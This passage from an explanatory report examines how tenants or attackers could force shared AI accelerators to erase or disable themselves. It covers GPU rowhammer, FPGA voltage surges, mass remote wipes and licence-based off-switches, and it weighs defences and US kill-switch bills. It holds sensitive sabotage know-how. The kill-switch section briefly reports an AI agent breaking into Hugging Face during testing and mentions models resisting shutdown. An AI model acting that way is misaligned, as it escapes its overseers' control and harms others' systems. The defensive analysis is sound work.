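An uncorrectable error also causes the GPU to permanently replace the affected row of memory with a spare at the next reset, according to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*. Each bank has eight spare rows. If a bank has used all eight and has another uncorrectable error, the GPU sets a failure flag. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues triggered this flag with the ninth error in one bank, within 18 hours.

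The flag can qualify the card for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. Lin and colleagues worry mainly about dishonest customers who set the flag to get a free replacement. On shared hardware, a tenant could also set it on a card that the operator wants to keep in service.

Operators' software may help such a tenant. Facebook Research's *row_remap*, a health check for GPU clusters, reports a critical fault if a row replacement has failed or is only waiting for a reset. Its documentation describes row remapping as a sign of memory defects that require a reset or a replacement. An operator who automatically withdraws every card with a critical fault would withdraw this one after the first error and might discard it after the ninth.

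This attack is the closest anyone has come to showing that a tenant's program can get hardware taken out of service. The card can still run programs after the flag is set, but its permanent record now looks like that of a card with failing memory, which an operator has good reason to distrust.

The demonstration raised the failure flag but did not get a card replaced. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* also requires a diagnostic tool to confirm the failure. An attacker in a cloud would also have to find a way back onto the same card after each reset, and a customer whose jobs crash one card nine times should attract attention. At the third replacement in a bank, Blackwell GPUs also try to substitute a whole spare channel of HBM. This postpones the failure flag, but spare channels are limited too.

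By using up the spares, which were meant for ordinary wear, a saboteur can also leave the card less safe for whoever uses it next. Lin and colleagues found that once a bank had no spares left, its errors came back in the same places after every reset, which made them predictable enough to use in an attempt to take over the machine.

### Whether data-centre accelerators are vulnerable

Nobody has yet shown the same attack on an accelerator with HBM. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the one HBM card they tested, an NVIDIA A30, or on several newer cards with other types of graphics memory. *GPUHammer* reports none on an A100, which also uses HBM.

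HBM can be vulnerable, however. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports inducing bit flips in HBM2 chips mounted on FPGA boards, with vulnerability varying considerably among the six chips tested. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports a related effect in four HBM2 chips, which had 1.6 to 2.4 times as many flips as when they sat idle. But those chips went one to four seconds without a refresh, far longer than in normal use. A test board also gives researchers direct control of the memory, while a tenant's program has to work through the GPU's caches and memory controller.

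*GPUHammer* suggests several reasons the A100 showed no flips. Its memory may be harder to disturb or have better defences. It also has error correction inside the memory chips, which could be repairing single flips before anyone sees them. In that case, a more intense attack might produce errors the chips can't repair, as happened on the A6000. *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's security notice suggests GPUs from several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected.

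NVIDIA's server GPUs from the A100 onwards include error containment, which aims to stop only the program that encountered the error. This would protect other tenants' jobs, but the GPU still retires the affected row, which uses up one of the card's spare rows.

Dividing the memory among tenants also gives only limited protection against sabotage. *GPUHammer* points out that NVIDIA's partitioning and confidential computing both keep different tenants' data out of the same memory bank, which prevents one tenant from corrupting another's model. But a saboteur can harm other tenants without reaching their data. The SGX-Bomb program damaged only its own memory, and the harm to others came entirely from the processor's response.

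### How a circuit shut down a shared FPGA

Tenants can also disturb parts other than memory. *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments* (Gerber, 2025), a master's thesis at Utah State University, describes an experiment that put two circuits on one FPGA to represent two tenants. One ran YOLOv3, an AI model that recognises objects in images. The other contained 25,600 small cells that only consumed power. Cloud providers rent out FPGAs but do not yet put several customers' circuits on the same chip.

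When thousands of cells switch on together, the voltage drops briefly until the power supply adjusts. Gerber hoped this would make the AI model produce wrong answers. With 12,000 cells switching on and off, the system stayed stable and every answer was correct to the last bit. With 13,000 cells, which took up only about 2.5 percent of the chip's logic, the board kept working correctly for several seconds and then crashed.

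The crash shut down the main supply rail, which on this board powered both the programmable circuits and the ordinary processor beside them. A second rail, which supplied an unused part of the chip, also failed because its regulator was wired to run only while the main rail was working. The board did not respond even through its debugging connection, and Gerber had to switch the power off and on.

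Repeating a surge mattered as much as its strength. Gerber could switch on as many as 20,000 cells once and leave them on without a crash, while switching on 25,000 always caused a crash. Each surge seems to have had some chance of tripping the supply, so an attacker who can repeat a moderate surge doesn't need an enormous one.

Gerber suspected that the voltage regulator had shut itself down, but did not confirm this. The regulator's protection against voltages that are too high or too low can keep the supply off after a fault. The investigation did rule out the FPGA's tamper monitor, which also checks for abnormal voltages. The owner can set the monitor's limits and choose its response, including a secure lockdown that resets the chip and disconnects its pins. Gerber proposes using the monitor to defend against this kind of attack.

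A monitor that locks the chip could work against a tenant who wants to steal or corrupt data, but it would help one who wants to stop other tenants' work. To be useful, the monitor would have to react before the regulator does, so the attacker might need fewer than 13,000 cells to trigger a lock. A very sensitive monitor might even lock the chip at 12,000 cells, a level at which the AI model worked perfectly.

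The harm would then depend on which response the owner had chosen. A lockdown could lose work, while an erasure could also lose data. If the monitor blew fuses, a customer renting a small part of the chip could destroy the whole chip.

A GPU tenant cannot design circuits but can write a program that alternates between idling and working at full power. There seems to be no published test of whether such a program could trip a voltage-based tamper sensor on an accelerator. Petrie's proposed voltage detectors, which would reset a chip's operating allowance, should be tested against such programs before anyone relies on them.

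### Can any tenant produce this signal from software?

Before connecting any signal to a severe response, a designer should ask whether a tenant could produce it, including a malicious tenant who controls several accounts, runs whatever the service allows, and keeps trying for weeks. If so, that signal alone should not be enough to erase other tenants' keys or disable the hardware.

| Signal | Can a tenant produce it? | Evidence |
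|---|---|---|
| Failed memory-integrity check | Yes | An Intel desktop processor with SGX |
| Uncorrectable memory error | Yes, on some cards | An A6000 with GDDR6; not shown with HBM |
| Abnormal supply voltage | Yes, on at least one board | Gerber's FPGA; not tested on accelerators |
| High temperature or altered radio echo | Partly | Processor load shifted both in Staat and colleagues' server |
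| Temperature far below that of the room | Very unlikely | A program can produce heat but has no way to chill the chip |
| Broken mesh track | No known way | The mesh is separate from the circuits that tenants use |

The two temperature rows show that readings from the same sensor can warrant different responses. Unusual cold could reasonably trigger an erasure because it helps a cold-boot attack, while unusual heat would usually warrant only a pause.

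The test also affects voting rules. A change in load can disturb several sensors at once, so if a rule requires two votes, one tenant's workload might trigger both. At least one vote should come from a signal that no tenant can produce, such as a broken mesh track.

The manufacturer should run the most disruptive programs it can devise on the finished system and record how far each sensor reading moves. Reasoning alone is not enough, since Intel's assumption about SGX was plausible until somebody tried to break it. The manufacturer should repeat the test as attacks improve, because error correction on the A6000 passed in 2025 and failed in 2026. The chance that a later test will fail is another reason to avoid permanent responses, since the manufacturer can update a rule in firmware but cannot repair a blown fuse.

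A signal that fails the test may still indicate a real attack. The memory errors in *GPUThor*, for example, could be part of an attempt to take over the host. The operator should respond to them, but with measures that are easy to reverse, such as ending the suspected tenant's session. The test is simpler to apply to commands and login attempts, since a tenant or outsider can send them without disturbing the hardware.

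### Making the signals harder to produce

Rate limits address the cause directly. A memory controller could slow down any program that keeps accessing the same rows, and a power controller could limit how quickly a tenant's load rises. Researchers have developed memory access limits for ordinary processors, and Lin and colleagues think some could be extended to GPUs, but nobody has measured how much they would slow GPUs down. Some legitimate programs would also slow down, but that is much less harmful than a crash.

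An operator can set a simpler limit, without new hardware, by barring a customer from a card that has just crashed while running that customer's job. Each account could then cause only one uncorrectable error per card, so an attacker would need nine accounts to set the failure flag on an A6000.

Working out which tenant caused a signal (attribution) allows a narrower response but can conflict with privacy. Rowhammer produces an unusual number of cache misses (requests that the processor's fast local memory cannot answer), but SGX hid each enclave's count so that nobody could use it to spy on the enclave. Jang and colleagues found that processor-wide counters still registered the activity. Such counters can detect an attack but are less useful for identifying who is responsible.

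GPUs count corrected errors, and a sudden rise can give an early warning. Lin and colleagues found that this count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. An ordinary user can also read it to see whether an attack is making progress. NVIDIA advises monitoring corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and row replacements, and reviewing how tenants share GPUs, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a network for sharing research computers. OSG warns that a driver update alone does not solve the problem.

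These records are more useful when the operator compares them with the list of who was using each card. Errors that follow one customer from card to card are likely caused by that customer's program, while errors that stay with one card whoever is using it probably come from faulty memory. Checking this before discarding a card would keep the operator from throwing away working hardware, which is the most expensive result of a forced trigger.

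A tamper monitor could better distinguish a tenant's surge from an intruder's interference if it had its own power supply and measured the voltage on both sides of the regulator. A voltage drop on the chip's side alone, while the workload was drawing more current, would suggest that a tenant caused it. Gerber's measurements give this idea some support. An oscilloscope connected near the regulator could not pick out the surges because capacitors between the regulator and the chip had smoothed them. A sensor there would rarely react to a tenant, but it could also miss a very brief disturbance that an intruder applied directly to the chip.

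Stronger memory protection would make the errors rarer. Lin and colleagues recommend error correction that can repair several wrong bits, or memory that counts how often a program accesses each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before errors occur. Both have drawbacks. The A6000's existing error correction already takes up about 6 percent of its memory.

Researchers have found ways past earlier memory defences. In 2017, Jang and colleagues suggested that target row refresh, which looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, could be effective against SGX-Bomb. The A6000's memory appears to have a defence of this kind. *GPUHammer* found that it could track only 16 rows per bank, and bypassed it by accessing more rows than that.

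## Remote orders, failed logins and expired licences

An accelerator can also erase or disable itself because it receives a message, or because a message it needs doesn't arrive. An administrator may order it to erase its keys, somebody may enter the wrong password too often, or a licence may expire. An attacker doesn't need to drill into the accelerator or run a demanding workload to force one of these responses, and may be able to reach thousands of accelerators as easily as one.

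### How an accelerator can check an order

Before obeying a remote order, an accelerator has to verify who issued it, usually through a digital signature. The authority computes the signature from the text of the order and a private key that nobody else holds, and the accelerator checks it with the matching public key. Changing a single character of the order makes the signature invalid. The public key can't create signatures, so an intruder who extracts it from one accelerator can't use it to command the others.

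A valid signature doesn't show that an order is new. An attacker could record a genuine order and send it again, which is called a replay attack. To prevent this, the accelerator can generate a random number, called a challenge, and accept only an order that includes it. This requires a connection in both directions. Alternatively, the orders can be numbered, and the accelerator can reject any number that isn't higher than the last. That works even when the accelerator can't reply, but it has to remember the number when the power is off. An attacker who intercepts a numbered order could hold it back and deliver it at the worst moment. An expiry time prevents this if the accelerator has a clock that the attacker can't change.

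The signed text should also state the action and the serial numbers of the accelerators it applies to, so that an order to erase one accelerator can't be used to erase another. If the format allows "all accelerators" as a target, one mistaken or stolen signature can erase or disable the whole fleet.

### Arming before firing

Rocket launch sites have dealt with a similar danger for decades. A rocket that leaves its course can kill people on the ground, so a safety officer has to be able to destroy it. But a false command would destroy a healthy rocket. The Space Shuttle's system therefore needed two commands. "Arm" prepared the explosive charges and lit a warning light in the cockpit, and "fire" set them off. In January 1986 the safety officer sent both commands to destroy Challenger's two boosters, which had flown on after the rest of the vehicle broke up.

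An accelerator could handle orders the same way. The first order would stop new jobs from starting, give running jobs time to save checkpoints, and alert the operator. The second would carry out the erasure or disablement. If the second order didn't arrive within, say, an hour, the accelerator would return to normal. Requiring two orders protects against mistakes even when one person sends both, but it protects against a stolen account only if the orders have to come from two people with separate keys.

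The safety officer has seconds between the two commands, while a data centre can usually wait much longer. If a drill comes through the casing, the accelerator's own sensors have to trigger the response, because it must happen within milliseconds, faster than any remote administrator could react. Remote orders suit slower threats, such as a stolen account or a tenant who is misusing the hardware. An operator could let a pause take effect immediately, but delay an erasure by an hour and a permanent disablement by a day. The delay helps only if somebody who can cancel the order sees the warning.

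### The Stryker wipe

On 11 March 2026 attackers erased devices at the medical technology company Stryker using the company's own management software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued an alert about the attack. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attackers abused Microsoft Intune, which IT departments use to manage laptops and phones remotely. Intune includes a command for wiping lost or stolen devices.

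According to a BleepingComputer article that Fixed Intel republished, the attackers took over an administrator's account and used it to create a new account with the highest privileges. They then wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, or about 440 a minute, though the 80,000 figure comes from one unnamed source. Handala, a group backed by Iran, claimed responsibility and put the number at more than 200,000 systems, according to MassDevice. Cybersecurity Dive says only that it was in the thousands. There is little doubt about the attackers' method, but the number of devices they wiped remains uncertain.

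The wipe disrupted Stryker's manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and Britain's National Health Service had to set up an interim ordering system. Stryker was fully operational again by 9 April, but the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings. Some employees who had connected their personal devices to the company's system lost private data. They were in a similar position to tenants on a shared accelerator, because somebody else's administrator could erase their data.

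The wipe commands were genuine and came from the devices' own management system, so stronger signatures would not have helped. CISA's advice therefore focuses on administrators. WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident* summarises it as giving each administrator as few privileges as possible, using phishing-resistant logins, and requiring a second administrator to approve sensitive actions. The first administrator's account must not be able to control the second approval, because an attacker who can create administrators may otherwise create the second approver too.

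A limit on how many devices can be wiped per hour would have reduced the damage even after a complete takeover. If a separate signing service had capped approvals at 100 wipes an hour, the attackers could have erased at most 300 devices in those three hours. The signing service has to enforce the limit because a single device has no information about how many others have received the same order. Ordinary administrators must not be able to change the service's settings.

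The same limit would slow a justified response. Erasing 10,000 accelerators at 100 an hour takes more than four days. An operator could allow faster orders when more people approve them, and exempt pauses because tenants can recover from them. Permanent disablement needs a much lower limit than erasure because nobody could repair accelerators that had blown their fuses on a false order, whereas Stryker could reinstall the software on a wiped laptop.

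### When failed logins cause erasure

If a device erases itself after a few failed logins, anyone who can reach the login page can trigger the erasure by typing wrong passwords, even without an account.

On the Thales HSMs described earlier, three failed logins in a row by the security officer erase the entire module, and the customer can't raise that number. Ten failures by the security officer of a single partition erase only that partition. The three-failure rule makes sense for a module in a locked room with a separate management network. If an accelerator had the same rule and its login page was open to the internet, anyone could erase every tenant's keys within seconds.

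The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in most PCs and many servers, counts wrong passwords and, after too many, stops accepting passwords for a while without erasing its keys. According to Microsoft, Windows sets current TPMs to lock after 32 failures and to subtract one failure from the count every ten minutes, so an attacker gets 32 quick guesses and then one every ten minutes. The owner can clear the lock with a separate password, but one wrong attempt at that password disables this option for a set time.

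A device can also lengthen the delay after each failure, for example by doubling it from one second to two, then four, and so on. The table compares these rules for an attacker trying to guess a random six-digit PIN.

| Rule | Guesses in the first year | Chance of finding the PIN | What a saboteur can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase after three failures | 3 | 0.0003 percent | Erase the device within seconds |
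| TPM as set by Windows | About 52,600 | 5.3 percent | Keep it locked with one wrong guess every ten minutes |
| Delay doubles each time | 25 | 0.0025 percent | Lock out the owner for about as long as the attack has already lasted |
| Delay doubles up to one hour | About 8,800 | 0.9 percent | Keep it locked with one wrong guess an hour |

Doubling the delay after each failed login stops guessing almost as well as erasure does, and running jobs can continue while the login is locked. The operator can limit the disruption further by counting failures separately for each account and network address, and by keeping a second login method that works only from inside the building.

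Erasing a device after failed logins also mainly protects short PINs that people have to remember. An accelerator's administrators can log in with a random 128-bit key stored on a hardware token. An attacker making a billion guesses a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding it. With such a key, erasing the device after three failures adds no useful protection and creates a serious risk of sabotage.

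### How a licence-based off-switch works

An attacker can often block a remote order by disconnecting the network. Petrie's off-switch, introduced earlier, avoids this problem by making the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission. Each of the thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design goes through the same steps independently:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero.
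2. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, to an outside authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the licence is valid, the block raises its allowance by a fixed amount.
5. The block controls some simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right. Each time it performs the operation, the allowance falls by one.
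6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block refuses to perform the operation until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents replay attacks. The chip also stores no secret that a thief could extract, because a public key can't sign licences.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Petrie suggests mixing several designs in one chip so that a single flaw doesn't defeat them all. This is a paper design, and nobody has reported building or testing it in an accelerator.

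The allowance measures work, not time, so a chip training a model at full speed uses it up sooner than a mostly idle one. During a long interruption, the busiest tenants' chips would stop first.

### A power cut during a licensing outage

Petrie recognises that a network failure could prevent licences from arriving. The paper suggests licences that last for days, so the operator has time to restore the connection, and emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. These measures work well as long as the chips stay on, but they fail if the chips lose power, because each block starts again from zero.

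Suppose the licensing service goes down at noon, and 100,000 accelerators have enough allowance for three more days, so tenants notice nothing. At three o'clock, a fault cuts the data centre's power for one minute. The accelerators all restart with no allowance. None can work until the licensing service returns, so tenants cannot resume their jobs even if their checkpoints are perfect.

Data centres have batteries and generators, so the two failures would seldom coincide by chance, though a storm can cut power and network cables together. An attacker could also flood the licensing service with traffic and then interrupt the power, which is easier than breaking into thousands of chips. Routine resets could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. An H100 in confidential mode resets between tenants, and if a reset also cleared the allowance, every change of tenant would need fresh licences.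 So the blocks should keep their allowance through an ordinary reset and lose it only when the power goes off.

The fleet would take time to restart after the licensing service was restored. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block a day. Restarting 100,000 accelerators would then take 100 million signatures. A service with just enough capacity for the normal daily load would need 12 hours to produce them.

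The order in which the service issues licences also matters, because a chip works properly only when all its blocks have them. If the service answered requests in random order, then after 99 percent of the blocks had licences, the chance that a given chip had all 1,000 would be 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004 percent, and only about four of the 100,000 accelerators would be running. If it finished one chip before starting the next, 99,000 would be running by then.

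Carrying licences by hand is possible, because the random numbers from one chip fill only about 10 kilobytes, and those from 100,000 chips would fit on a memory stick. But somebody has to take the numbers to the authority and bring the licences back, and the chips have to stay on in the meantime. After another power cut, the blocks would generate new numbers and the licences on the stick would no longer work.

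If each chip could run for an hour after starting while it waits for a licence, a thief could use it indefinitely by restarting it every hour. A safer design would limit the number of these emergency starts and permanently record each one. One of Petrie's alternative block designs already records each licence by setting an antifuse, and 2,000 antifuses would last for five years of daily licences. A few more could count emergency starts. Allowing perhaps 20 would let an honest operator get through 20 badly timed power cuts while limiting a thief to 20 hours of use.

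### Lost keys and expired certificates

If someone destroys every copy of the signing keys, no authority can issue new licences, and the chips stop for good once their allowances run out. The owner can't install a replacement key because the public key is part of the chip's wiring. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places, storing the keys in certified HSMs, and guarding the sites. But HSMs erase their keys when they detect tampering and, in some cases, after a few failed logins, so at least one backup should be outside any HSM, for example as encrypted pieces in separate vaults.

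More backups make it less likely that the keys will be lost but more likely that a thief will find one. Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. This also limits the damage from a loss, since with ten equal batches, permanently losing one key would disable a tenth of the chips.

An expired certificate can disable hardware without any attack. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to an organisation, and it usually has an expiry date. On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world because Oculus had let the certificate for part of their software expire. The expired certificate also prevented automatic updates from repairing the fault, so owners had to download and install a fix by hand.

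Petrie's blocks contain public keys, which don't expire by themselves. But the servers that request and deliver the licences would probably rely on certificates, as most secure internet connections do. If one expired unnoticed, the accelerators would keep working until their allowances ran out, perhaps several days later. An operator could find the fault in that time if the system gave a warning when the first licence failed to arrive. The repair software also needs a certificate with a different expiry date.

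### How many people should hold the keys

To guard against theft of the signing keys, Petrie suggests requiring a quorum of holders to use them. The number is hard to choose because requiring more approvals makes the keys harder to misuse but also makes it more likely that too few holders will be available.

Suppose five people each hold one part of the signing power. Each has a 5 percent chance of being compromised and, separately, a 5 percent chance of being unreachable when needed. If the quorum is *k*, an attacker needs to compromise at least *k* holders, and the system fails when at least 6 − *k* are unreachable. The binomial formula used earlier for sensors gives these risks:

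| Approvals needed | Chance that an attacker controls a quorum | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 22.6 percent | 0.00003 percent |
| Two of five | 2.3 percent | 0.003 percent |
| Three of five | 0.12 percent | 0.12 percent |
| Four of five | 0.003 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Five of five | 0.00003 percent | 22.6 percent |

A single person holding the whole key would have a 5 percent chance of each failure. Requiring three of five keyholders reduces both chances to about one in 860. Requiring all five makes misuse almost impossible but fails 23 percent of the time.

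These figures assume the holders are independent. If all five use the same software, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw in it and compromising all of them, the chance of misuse with three of five rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. The holders should therefore use different equipment and work for different organisations, preferably in different countries.

If too few holders can be reached to form a quorum, the accelerators keep running when the holders' signatures are needed to approve shutdown orders, but the entire fleet eventually stops when they are needed to approve licences. Requiring all five holders to sign licences would also let any one of them stop every accelerator by refusing, as a compromised holder might. Counting both unreachable holders and refusals, licensing would fail 40 percent of the time if all five had to sign and 0.8 percent of the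 time if any three were enough.

For licences, the best quorum is therefore about half the holders, or slightly fewer if stopping honest work would do more harm than an unauthorized licence. An order to disable accelerators permanently should require a higher quorum, because it can't be undone if it is a mistake, and other responses are still available if it is delayed.

### NVIDIA's objection and the replies

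In August 2025 NVIDIA published a statement opposing such controls in its GPUs. It argued that a switch that someone other than the owner can use is a permanent weakness, which criminals and hostile states will try to find. NVIDIA cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and would have held the keys to. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. NVIDIA also rejected the comparison with the remote-wipe function on phones, because that is optional software under the user's control.

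The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes a similar argument against the Senate's original version of the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop chip smuggling, in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. It cites a clause about changing how illicitly acquired chips function, and concludes that manufacturers would in effect have to install a kill switch. An attacker who found a flaw in that switch could then disable chips in hospitals or critical infrastructure. But the clause would only have required two government departments to examine whether such methods were feasible.

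The Stryker attack supports NVIDIA's main point, since the attackers used a function meant to protect lost devices to wipe tens of thousands of devices. It also weakens NVIDIA's distinction between the two kinds of control. Intune's wipe command is ordinary software that Stryker chose to use, and Stryker controlled it until the attackers took over an administrator's account. Giving the owner control doesn't prevent a mass wipe if a single account can order one.

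Supporters of off-switches reply that the alternatives are also risky. Petrie accepts that physical control of data centres is the simplest way to govern AI chips, but argues that companies and governments often put chips in places with little oversight, where others can steal or divert them. An off-switch would be especially valuable if researchers suddenly discovered that a common way of training AI was dangerous. Petrie's design addresses part of NVIDIA's objection by storing no secret on the chip, using separate keys for different batches and requiring a quorum. The central problem remains that whoever can stop the licences can stop the chips. Petrie concedes that a flaw in the blocks could also prevent legitimate use, but expects chip designers to control this risk as they do for other parts of a chip.

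GPU makers already have some of this power. An H100 starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so somebody who stole NVIDIA's signing key could probably write an update that stops the GPU from working. Even a GPU without a kill switch therefore depends on how well its maker guards its signing key, though this doesn't justify adding a second such key. NVIDIA's objection is strongest against a system that lets one organisation stop every chip, and much weaker against one that only reports where a chip is.

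### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two bills in the US Congress bear on this dispute, and neither would require a chip to disable itself.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) applies to companies that operate large AI models and sell access to them. Training the model must have used computing power worth more than $100 million, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to:

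- stop a model from producing answers,
- cut off all users, or only those who pose a risk,
- shut the model down.

A company can do all of this in software and leave its accelerators free for other work. The bill doesn't mention erasing or disabling chips, and a cloud provider that only rents out accelerators would probably fall outside it. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model, reducing its computing power, or moving users to an earlier version.

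Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, such as a model resisting a shutdown or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The department could then order a proportionate response, including a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, so it could not comply by erasing accelerators that held the only copy. It would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them.

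The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would then have five days to decide, and if it did not respond, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The bill gives these rights of appeal only to the company. A hospital that depended on the model could not use them and would at most receive a warning.

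Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only models offered to others. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

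### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in May 2025, is about finding smuggled chips. In March 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the House version.

In June Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding similar language to the annual defence bill. The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips for data centres have a "chip security mechanism", a way to verify that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden country. The mechanism need not be in the chip. It could be a periodic inspection, a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or a signal exchanged with a server at a known location to show roughly where the chip is. The requirements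 would not apply to chips in the United States.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says that NVIDIA privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America. Inspections are only one of the options in the House committee's version, and the bill describes them as "periodic". Rehman (2026) objects to this in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, arguing that inspections should be random or at very short notice so that nobody can move incriminating items before the inspectors arrive. An advantage for tenants is that inspections needn't interrupt any jobs.

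The June amendment is also more lenient than Petrie's design when a signal is missing. If a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location, the department could require someone to report the failure, after allowing reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The tenants' jobs could keep running in the meantime.

The amendment states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) It also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This wording is weaker than a ban, because it leaves the department's other export-control powers intact and does not clearly rule out a later regulation requiring chips to disable themselves. The amendment also calls for yearly studies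 of further methods to prevent unauthorized use, and the department could later make those methods compulsory.

The defence bill is the Act's most likely route into law. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip-export measures to the bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text came out on 8 December. It includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and reports that the House could vote that week.

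They also report that the bill would require the Commerce Department to introduce a licence for remote access to AI chips. This would be a legal permit, unlike Petrie's cryptographic licence, so a chip would not stop working when the permit expired. But foreign tenants might lose access to rented accelerators even though the hardware still worked normally.

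## Keeping the response to one tenant or one device

Carrying out a signed order against one accelerator may also interrupt others that share its key, power supply or network link. Similarly, a response aimed at one tenant may interrupt others using the same accelerator at the same time. Any response affects at least the smallest part that the hardware can erase or restart separately.

### What spreads a response

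Tenants usually share several of the following:

- Keys. If one key encrypts two tenants' data, erasing it destroys both. Keys can also spread between machines. In a scheme for encrypted clusters in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each node sends its session key to every node that receives its data. A break-in at one node therefore exposes the keys of all the nodes that send to it, and each of them needs a new one.
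- Memory controllers. In the SGX-Bomb attack, one program's damaged data made an Intel processor lock the controller that every program needed.
- Power. The crash on Gerber's FPGA also stopped the processor beside the programmable circuits, because both used the same supply rail.
- Firmware. All partitions of a GPU depend on the same firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset, so replacing suspect firmware interrupts every tenant on the GPU.
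- Interconnect. When a GPU fails, a healthy GPU linked to it may report an error just because the link went down, according to NVIDIA's *Xid Errors*. An automatic response to that report could erase the wrong GPU.
- The enclosure. A break in the wall of a shared enclosure puts every accelerator inside at risk, and the sensor seldom shows which one the intruder wants.

### How Intel TDX ends one virtual machine

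Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) respond to corrupted memory more narrowly than SGX did. TDX protects a whole virtual machine from the operator's own software. Hildenbrand (2021), in *KVM*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, quotes fellow developer Kirill Shutemov's description of how the processor checks memory:

1. When the processor writes a cache line (a 64-byte block) of protected data, the memory controller calculates a 28-bit cryptographic checksum and stores it in the memory's error-correction bits.
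2. When the processor reads the line back, the controller checks the data against the checksum.
3. If they don't match, the processor marks the line as corrupted, or "poisons" it.
4. If software then tries to use the poisoned data, the processor normally raises a machine check, its signal for a hardware fault.

A random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching the checksum.

The TDX module, the trusted software that manages the protected virtual machines, then determines how much to stop. Intel lists a status code for a machine check caused by a failed integrity check, in which case the module disables the affected virtual machine and blocks access to its private memory. For some other faults, it disables only one of the virtual machine's processors. A separate code covers a processor that encounters an error belonging to one tenant's virtual machine while running another's.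 Intel classes this error as recoverable, so the tenant whose machine was running need not lose its work.

If an attacker flips a bit in its own memory, that should normally end only the attacker's virtual machine, not freeze the whole computer as it did with SGX.

### Failures that still reach the whole server

In a worse case that Shutemov describes, the processor core cannot continue after encountering poisoned data and performs an "unbreakable shutdown", which can bring down the whole system. Hildenbrand asked why the processor would shut down, objecting that the right response to such a fault was to end the affected process. An operator who relies on TDX to keep tenants apart should therefore still plan for losing the server.

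Early TDX hardware also had an erratum, a design fault that the maker documents after release. Huang (2023), in *x86/cpu*, a note accompanying a Linux kernel change, explains that integrity failures were never supposed to affect the host, meaning the operator's own system software. But on Intel's Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids processors, writing less than a full cache line to a tenant's protected memory silently poisons the line. If the host later reads that line, the machine check occurs in the host and can stop every tenant's work.

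Ordinary writes don't cause this, because the processor reads the full line, changes it and writes it all back. A few special instructions write only part of a line, and devices that access memory directly, including accelerators, can do the same. The operator should therefore restrict which memory each accelerator can reach.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes the problem as hard to trigger and as a theoretical result of a kernel bug. It also warns that the system reports the event as a "Hardware error" even though software caused it. Linux now prints an extra message on affected machines, which may keep an operator from replacing working memory.

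Suspending a server to memory, or putting it into a deeper sleep state, also permanently destroys every protected virtual machine on it, because the hardware resets TDX. Linux prevents this by not allowing TDX to be used together with those sleep states.

### How NVIDIA contains memory errors

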